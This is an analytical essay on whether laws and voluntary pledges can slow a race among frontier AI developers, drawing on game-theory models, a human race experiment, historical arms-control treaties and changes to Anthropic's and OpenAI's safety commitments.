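In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With these values, pacing is worth 0.4. Racing is worth about 0.435 if the hazard is 0.3, exactly 0.4 if it is 0.5, and 0.370 if it is 0.7. The units of time are abstract, but at this discount rate a profit one unit away is worth 5% of a profit today, so it is reasonable to think of a unit as a decade. A hazard of 0.7 then means about a 50% chance of disaster in ten years of racing.

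When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium. A firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of racing, whatever the other firm does, so neither will accept the lower value of pacing.

A second cutoff is the hazard above which a leader should slow down even if its rival never will. A leader that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because it doesn't get the benefit of its rival slowing down too. With the same numbers, this is 1. Above a hazard of 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by staying at the threshold for a while.

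Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold. The leader can either race immediately or wait for its rival to catch up before racing again. Waiting is worth 0.3396 to it and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it would race immediately for a gain of about 1.5%.

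Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would be 0.1 and 0.2. Governments could therefore help by paying for safety research as well as by restricting developers. But delay makes pacing harder to start. If the firms are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth and leaves them exposed for too long, so the leader prefers to keep racing.

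### Hidden models

An agreement to pace can be self-enforcing because each firm threatens to race if the other does. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, so Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when a firm's new capabilities become visible, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a lag. A cheating firm can use the lag to build a lead that its rival never closes.

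With a hazard of 0.7 and the other numbers as before, pacing is still worth 0.4. Secretly racing is worth about 0.387 if the lag is 0.1 units of time and 0.411 if it is 0.3. Pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than about 0.2 units, or two years if a unit is a decade. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the second cutoff, but no amount of openness can sustain it if the hazard is below the first.

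Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but in their model teams choose their precautions once and cannot react afterwards, so they can only use information to cut their safety margins more precisely. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a cheat and respond. A law that made companies reveal their progress would probably do more good if it also gave someone a way to respond.

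### How much a common rule could slow a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the length of the delay. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The "takeoff period" runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

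When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule instead holds every lab to the same research share, set to maximize their joint payoff, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The difference comes from how much risk reduction a lab requires in return for waiting. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the cost of delayed profits. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points: 0.25 for delayed profits, 0.5 because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because it wants to take the prize from the others.

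Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is also more willing to chase a prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

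One lab slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one lab slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three labs. That is still a large reduction for one lab to make, but the lab gives up most of its chance at the prize.

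Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces the risk less than hoped. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan thinks the White House Accord, which sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

Gan also finds, more surprisingly, that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. Gan admits that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

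Gan warns that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted how strongly the prize depends on speed until racing labs would choose the 18-month pace. Because the 18 months were assumed, only the 69 months are a result.

The adjustment also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan reports that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though he thinks the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

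The common rule is hard to imagine as a law because it would let labs spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a ban. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, it can reduce the risk from 75% to 47% at best. This smaller reduction is probably a better guide to what a legislature might achieve, and it is still larger than the reduction from one lab's restraint.

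### People playing a race game

These models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round: 2.4 rather than 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

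The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability that depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who finished behind did not face this risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it didn't. The group with a 10% risk, which they added later, did differ from the others, but a figure caption and the regression results in the paper give opposite directions for the difference.

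The result in the title comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these failures. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. Among players in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step further behind. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title is therefore stronger than the data support. Even if falling behind did make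 players choose Unsafe more often, fear need not be the reason, because players who already expected to lose would not expect taking risks to leave them worse off.

Language models are not a good substitute for human players here. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same game. Some could recite the rules but did not keep track of the score, and models that chose Unsafe about equally often reacted differently to being ahead or behind.

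The game's payoffs help explain why a 90% risk did not make people careful. Over the expected nine rounds, a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe earns 5.4 points. A player who also always chooses Unsafe earns 68 points but has a 90% chance of losing them, which averages 6.8. Choosing Unsafe is therefore slightly better against such an opponent, although two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each.

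### What a law would have to change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a common floor works only if the follower obeys it. Suppose the leader takes every precaution, and the follower could break the law and win with a safety level just under 0.8. If e is 0.4, obeying is worth 0.6 to the follower and cheating is worth nearly 0.8. A fine would have to be about a quarter of the prize to deter cheating, assuming a court can collect it only if no disaster happens. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the fine must be half the prize.

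If e is 1, obeying is worth nothing to the follower, so only the certain loss of the whole prize would deter it. The claim that no fine compares with losing the race is therefore roughly true of existential rivals but false of ordinary competitors. The law cannot set a high enough penalty to deter a team with e = 1, so it has to prevent the violation physically, for instance by cutting off the team's computing power.

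The law could also make losing the race less bad. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If e is 1 and the teams value the gifts as much as their own profits, promising half the prize would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and promising 80% would raise it to 1. A tax could have a similar effect, but companies would probably value the government's spending less than their own profits.

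In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the law's task depends on the hazard. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, it may be enough to convince each firm that the other will slow down and to let each verify that the other has. At lower levels of hazard, firms would rather race than slow down together, and only a penalty will stop them.

In the middle range, the law can also make cheating more attractive. If it requires the honest firm to keep pacing after its rival cheats, it removes the threat that kept the rival honest. With a hazard of 0.7, cheating against a firm that never responds is worth 0.455, compared with 0.4 for pacing, so to deter cheating the penalty would have to take at least 12% of what the cheat gains from its whole business. Legislators could instead release every firm from the limit once one of them breaks it, but the release would itself start the race.

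Gan's figures imply that, at the common rule's pace, a lab that arrives a month early gains about 2.7% of its expected payoff, after allowing for the extra danger to itself. To deter this, a penalty would have to be at least that large for every month gained. For a company that expected to be worth $1 trillion, this would be about $27 billion a month.

The experiment suggests that a penalty proportional to the amount of cheating would be too small in a close race, where a small violation can decide who wins. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize while facing a 10% risk of losing it, even in the group with the highest maximum risk. That player would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

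### What the models leave out

The models assume that everyone agrees about the danger, but real developers disagree. A firm that thought the hazard was 0.3 would expect to gain from racing no matter what a more worried competitor did. A law might therefore have to overcome sincere disagreement about the danger as well as the temptation to cheat.

The race models also treat capability as a single number and assume that precautions slow a company down or use up resources it could spend on speed. Some precautions may have benefits that offset this. A company whose AI systems behave reliably may win customers, and Amodei thinks responsible practices attract recruits. If so, obeying a rule puts a company at less of a disadvantage than the race models imply.

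The calculations for a common rule leave out competitors that the rule doesn't cover, such as Chinese developers under an American law. That law could work more like the second row of the table or more like the last, depending on how far behind the Chinese developers were and how closely they were racing each other.

The largest omission from these calculations is the government. They assume that a rule applies, so nobody can persuade a minister to waive it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the two governments would have to rely on the threat to resume racing because nobody could fine them.

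## When rival states kept or broke legal limits on weapons

Britain and Germany kept one legal limit on weapons throughout the Second World War, but a German submarine broke another on the day the war between them began. Explaining the difference is one way to find out what makes an agreement between rivals self-enforcing.

### Easy treaties and demanding ones

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that punishment matters little. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or unforeseen changes, and thought governments should settle them by consultation.

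Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) disagreed in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Governments choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues compare governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They suggest looking at a treaty's depth rather than counting breaches. Depth is how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway, and in these terms a binding constraint is a deep one.

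In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring cheating takes longer retaliation. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. The percentages depend on the numbers chosen, but the reasoning also applies to weapons, so a good record of compliance with treaties that require little is no reason to expect compliance with one that requires its members to give up a lot.

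### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new battleships. They stopped most of this construction with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which France and Italy also signed. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), the treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not build new capital ships for ten years. After that, a replacement could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in construction through 1936.

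This limit was deep enough that the signatories scrapped ships they had already started. In 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete.

Japan had wanted a higher ratio. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates accepted the treaty because an arms race would have strained the economy, and Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the American fleet would shrink too. The United States and Britain also agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

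The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and it hardly needed any. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. A government that saw a rival cheating would have had time to start building too, so cheating offered little advantage. Spies could not detect that a ship was a few hundred tons over the limit, but such a small excess mattered much less than an extra battleship.

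Competition moved to ships that the ratio did not cover. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, notes that Britain could not afford as many ships of this size as it needed to police its empire, so it sought lower limits in 1927 and 1930.

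After officers who resented the ratio gained influence, Japan's government gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty in December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was almost twice the old maximum size. The treaty had limited battleships for nearly fifteen years, but it could not stop Japan from leaving once its government no longer wanted the limits.

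It is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to law. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American programme and might have cut it anyway. But a government that cut its fleet alone would have had to trust the others to do the same, whereas the treaty set numerical limits that each government could hold the others to.

### Gas and submarines

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. The London Protocol of 1936 confirmed an older rule that submarines could not sink merchant ships without first making sure the people on board were safe. Britain and Germany had accepted both before they went to war in September 1939.

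The submarine rule failed almost immediately. On 3 September, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. According to Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the attack was probably a mistake. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the rule because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and keep the United States out. Britain thought the attack was deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the protocol. German submariners cited these measures when asking for permission to attack freely. By October, Germany was largely ignoring the rule against Britain, and Britain did the same the following spring.

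There were accidents with gas too, but neither side used them as a reason to start a gas war. When Polish mustard gas killed German soldiers at a bridge in 1939, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, and the army's chief of staff stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombs hit an American ship that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed servicemen and civilians, and the Allies tried to cover up the incident.

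Legro explains the difference by military culture, meaning each armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. German submariners had trained to attack merchant ships. British and German army officers disliked gas, which slowed their troops and let civilian chemists interfere in their work. Legro tests several theories on seven cases from the war, which also include the bombing of cities. His theory predicts all seven outcomes, while the usual assumption that armed forces always favour escalation predicts three. This is impressive, but the sample is small and covers only two countries, and Legro already knew how each service had behaved when he described its culture.

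Fear of retaliation must also have mattered. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Moral objections cannot explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield, because the same government murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

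Retaliation was a weaker threat at sea than with gas. Britain depended on imported food and fuel, while Germany had much less shipping to lose, so Germany could expect to gain even if both sides ignored the rule. Gas retaliation threatened both countries because each had crowded cities within range of enemy bombers.

Fear, too, is only a partial explanation. In 1942, the British army wanted to ignore reports of Japanese gas attacks in China because it thought India was vulnerable to gas. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

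The law against gas probably helped by giving both sides a simple limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can observe "no gas" without negotiating, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. The submarine rule was much less simple, because a captain had to identify a ship through a periscope, and a merchant ship with a gun or a radio could put him in danger if he surfaced to warn it.

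The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had broken the rule, but it did not base his sentence on this. As reasons, it cited a British order to sink ships on sight in the strait between Denmark and Norway, and unrestricted American submarine warfare in the Pacific.

### Reciprocity in other wars

Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, explains the laws of war as an equilibrium in which neither side gains by breaking them first. A treaty helps both sides know in advance what counts as a violation. In this account, a law can fail because one side openly rejects it, or because obeying it isn't in a side's interest, even when everyone understands it.

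Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* examines wars between states in the twentieth century, using data on how each country treated each enemy on nine subjects, such as gas, prisoners and civilians. States mostly obeyed the treaties on chemical weapons and mostly ignored limits on attacking civilians, while their treatment of prisoners varied. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to obey it, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states. If both enemies had ratified, each was more likely to respond in kind to the other's conduct. Compliance was also worse on subjects where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules, such as the treatment of prisoners, than on those where they had little, such as chemical weapons.

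About 4% of Germany's British and American prisoners of war died, compared with more than half of its Soviet prisoners. Germany's excuse was that the Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. That can hardly have been the main cause, since Nazi leaders had planned a war of annihilation against the Soviet Union, which Schmitt would have called an absolute enemy.

Morrow's results don't prove that signing a treaty changes behaviour. He treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply, and a country with that intention might have behaved well anyway. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* avoided part of this problem by using a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to comply. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect their enemies to. But survey answers may poorly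 predict what the same people would demand if they were losing a war.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

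The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that also did civilian research on drugs and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

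The United States kept the ban on biological weapons, but this is weak evidence that law can restrain a state, because the country had already decided to give them up. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The treaty required much more of the Soviet Union, which violated it.

Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, nobody could show them otherwise.

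### Missiles that inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of a NATO threat to deploy new American missiles in Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, NATO agreed in 1979 to accept the missiles in response to new Soviet ones, while the United States tried to negotiate limits on both. The first American missiles arrived in 1983. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

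The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by its deadline of 1 June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* shows an American and a Soviet officer signing the inspection report together after the destruction of the last of 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had most worried NATO.

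The treaty was deep because both countries destroyed modern weapons they would otherwise have kept. But it did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and each side still had thousands of other nuclear warheads. Each government could still deter an attack if the other cheated, so neither had to believe that the other was harmless.

Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles in the banned range.

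The United States waited five years after its public accusation before leaving the INF Treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, considers such delays typical, arguing that Washington values the negotiating process so highly that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF dispute fits that description. It also shows that a government may detect a breach and then do little about it, as Halyard's regulator did.

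### What inspectors might learn

Inspections can expose cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals don't simply agree to more of them because inspectors may learn more than whether a country is cheating. An officer who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A treaty therefore has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating without revealing so much that attacking the inspected country becomes attractive.

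In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches for it. An attempt to arm succeeds in any period with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the watching state notices it with probability τ. A treaty without inspectors can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is what the cheat gains by arming successfully instead of facing that conflict. The cost of trying to arm is k, and δ is how much the states value the next period compared with this one. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose when the other state finds out and ends the deal, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

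As an invented example, suppose the states are dividing something worth 50. A conflict would leave the watching state with 22 and its rival with 20, while successful arming would give the rival 38. S is then 8 and G is 18. If k is 0.2, δ is 0.98 and secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the treaty can hold if the chance of detection is at least 11%. If that 10% chance rises to 20%, the chance of detection has to be at least 28%, so weapons that a country can build quickly require closer monitoring.

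If spies and satellites can't provide this, the rival has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may help the watching state in a war. With the original numbers, if inspections raise the watching state's payoff for attacking from 22 to more than about 28, no treaty can survive because no division of the 50 would satisfy both states. The model implies that the states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only cheating.

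Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide.

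The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet officers in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed intrusive monitoring at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that such political changes can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's summary.

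These cases show that the trade-off exists, but not how often it is decisive. Officials who don't want a treaty have an incentive to say that inspections would endanger security. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show what share of those races better inspections would have prevented.

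The trade-off is harsher for technology with civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that an agreement is hardest to reach when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to examine many sites closely, and each visit may expose valuable information. Biology has this problem. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would not catch violators and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Commercial AI has the same problem, since one data centre can both serve customers and train a model for the military.

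### When legal limits held

No single case separates the effect of law from everything else, but together they support some conditions better than others.

- Each side could detect a serious breach in time to respond. The evidence for this is the strongest, because it fits both the successes with battleships and missiles and the failure with biological weapons, and the formal model gives the same result.
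- The victim of a breach could hit back. The evidence is fairly strong. Gas is the clearest example, and Morrow's data also show reciprocity, although fear of retaliation can produce restraint without any treaty.
- Obeying left each state able to defend itself. The evidence is suggestive. The INF Treaty fits well, and none of the four cases shows a government giving up a weapon that it expected to decide a conflict.
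- The people who would have used the weapon did not much want it. Legro's evidence for this is good but comes from one war, and restraint of this kind owes little to law.
- The limit covered every serious competitor. The evidence is weak, because it rests mainly on American complaints about China, and the United States also had Russian cheating as a reason to leave.
- The rule drew a clear line that both sides had formally accepted. The evidence is moderate. Morrow finds stronger reciprocity when both sides have ratified, but states that ratify may differ from those that don't.

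## Promises that developers make to bind themselves

The arms treaties that held let each side detect the other's cheating and respond. A company that makes a promise alone has no treaty partner, so someone else has to enforce the promise. A smoker who wants to quit can give a friend $1,000 and tell him to keep it if he ever sees him smoking. This works because the friend has the money and can see whether he smokes. If the smoker kept the money himself, he could smoke without losing it.

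### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set "AI Safety Levels" that specified the safeguards models would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

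Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing a Bloomberg report, describes an early test of the policy in February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own launches, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less capable than the staff had feared. Amodei called the decision painful. The episode shows that the policy, or at least the people who wrote it, could slow a release under pressure, but the delay was short and nobody outside the company could have required it.

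Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 2.2 to 14 May 2025. That version narrowed the security standard for the third safety level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with safeguards at that level. The change may have been sensible, but a company that couldn't meet its own standard could have narrowed it in the same way.

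Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem: the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The new version relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review. It also separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

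Anthropic's 2023 pledge lasted two years and five months. The company could have foreseen falling behind as easily in 2023 as in 2026. But by 2026 the models were closer to the dangerous thresholds, so keeping the pledge might actually have required a sacrifice.

People still disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised to pause development even if its competitors did not. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side pointed out that an earlier explanation of such commitments presented them mainly as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses. A commenter replied that the same text included a promise to delay development "if needed", which it would be strange to read as "unless other groups are not also delaying". A court asked to enforce the pledge would have faced the same argument.

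In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it convinces itself that the benefits exceed the risks. He still prefers that a company abandon its commitments openly rather than break them silently. He is right that this was more honest, but it also gave competitors reason to trust Anthropic's next pledge less.

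### OpenAI's escape clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, sets safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. The April 2025 version includes an exception that lets OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm first that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

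These conditions are better than nothing, especially the announcement, which gives competitors and legislators a chance to object. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and once a dangerous system is on the market, a company can nearly always argue that one more adds little risk. The clause could also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards when one developer is careless. Suppose four companies, each with a clause like this one, keep their safeguards at 8 out of 10, and a newcomer releases a comparable model with safeguards at 3. All four could then lower theirs to just above 3 without breaking a promise.

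In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but it doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or what its chances are. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety, has since overtaken OpenAI as a business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI has kept competing. It could reasonably answer that revenue isn't the trigger, and nobody has the standing to make it explain what would trigger the promise.

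### Whether a company's form can hold it to its purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue over this balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a recklessly released model has no such right. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless nobody of ordinary sound judgment would have approved it. If directors choose to slow down, this legal form therefore protects them against shareholders who want more profit, but it rarely forces them to slow down.

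OpenAI accepted stricter terms when it restructured in October 2025. It had been a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the new company and the right to appoint its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

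OpenAI's terms come closer to a binding promise than Anthropic's scaling policy did, because a state official can take OpenAI to court if it breaks them, and nobody could do that to Anthropic over its policy. The weak point is the committee. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect, and an attorney general would first have to find out that the directors had given way.

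Private plaintiffs have had less success. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares that have no financial value but entitle them to elect a majority of the board. But according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a single "Class F" share gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, which would take over only once enough founders had left. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than one designed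 for AI safety.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run. That makes it easier for the founders to keep a costly promise, because angry investors can't replace them. Investors also couldn't stop the founders from dropping such a promise.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company selling shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in late October 2026, therefore deserves more weight than a blog post. In it, Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose", a term it uses 42 times, as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but warns that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve this purpose. Anthropic also warns that new models could develop too quickly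 for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Such warnings protect Anthropic from lawsuits, so they are weaker evidence of what the company believes than the passages about strategy. In thezvi's reading of those passages, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but other pacing measures would have to apply across the industry. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A shareholder could reasonably complain that a long unilateral pause contradicted the prospectus.

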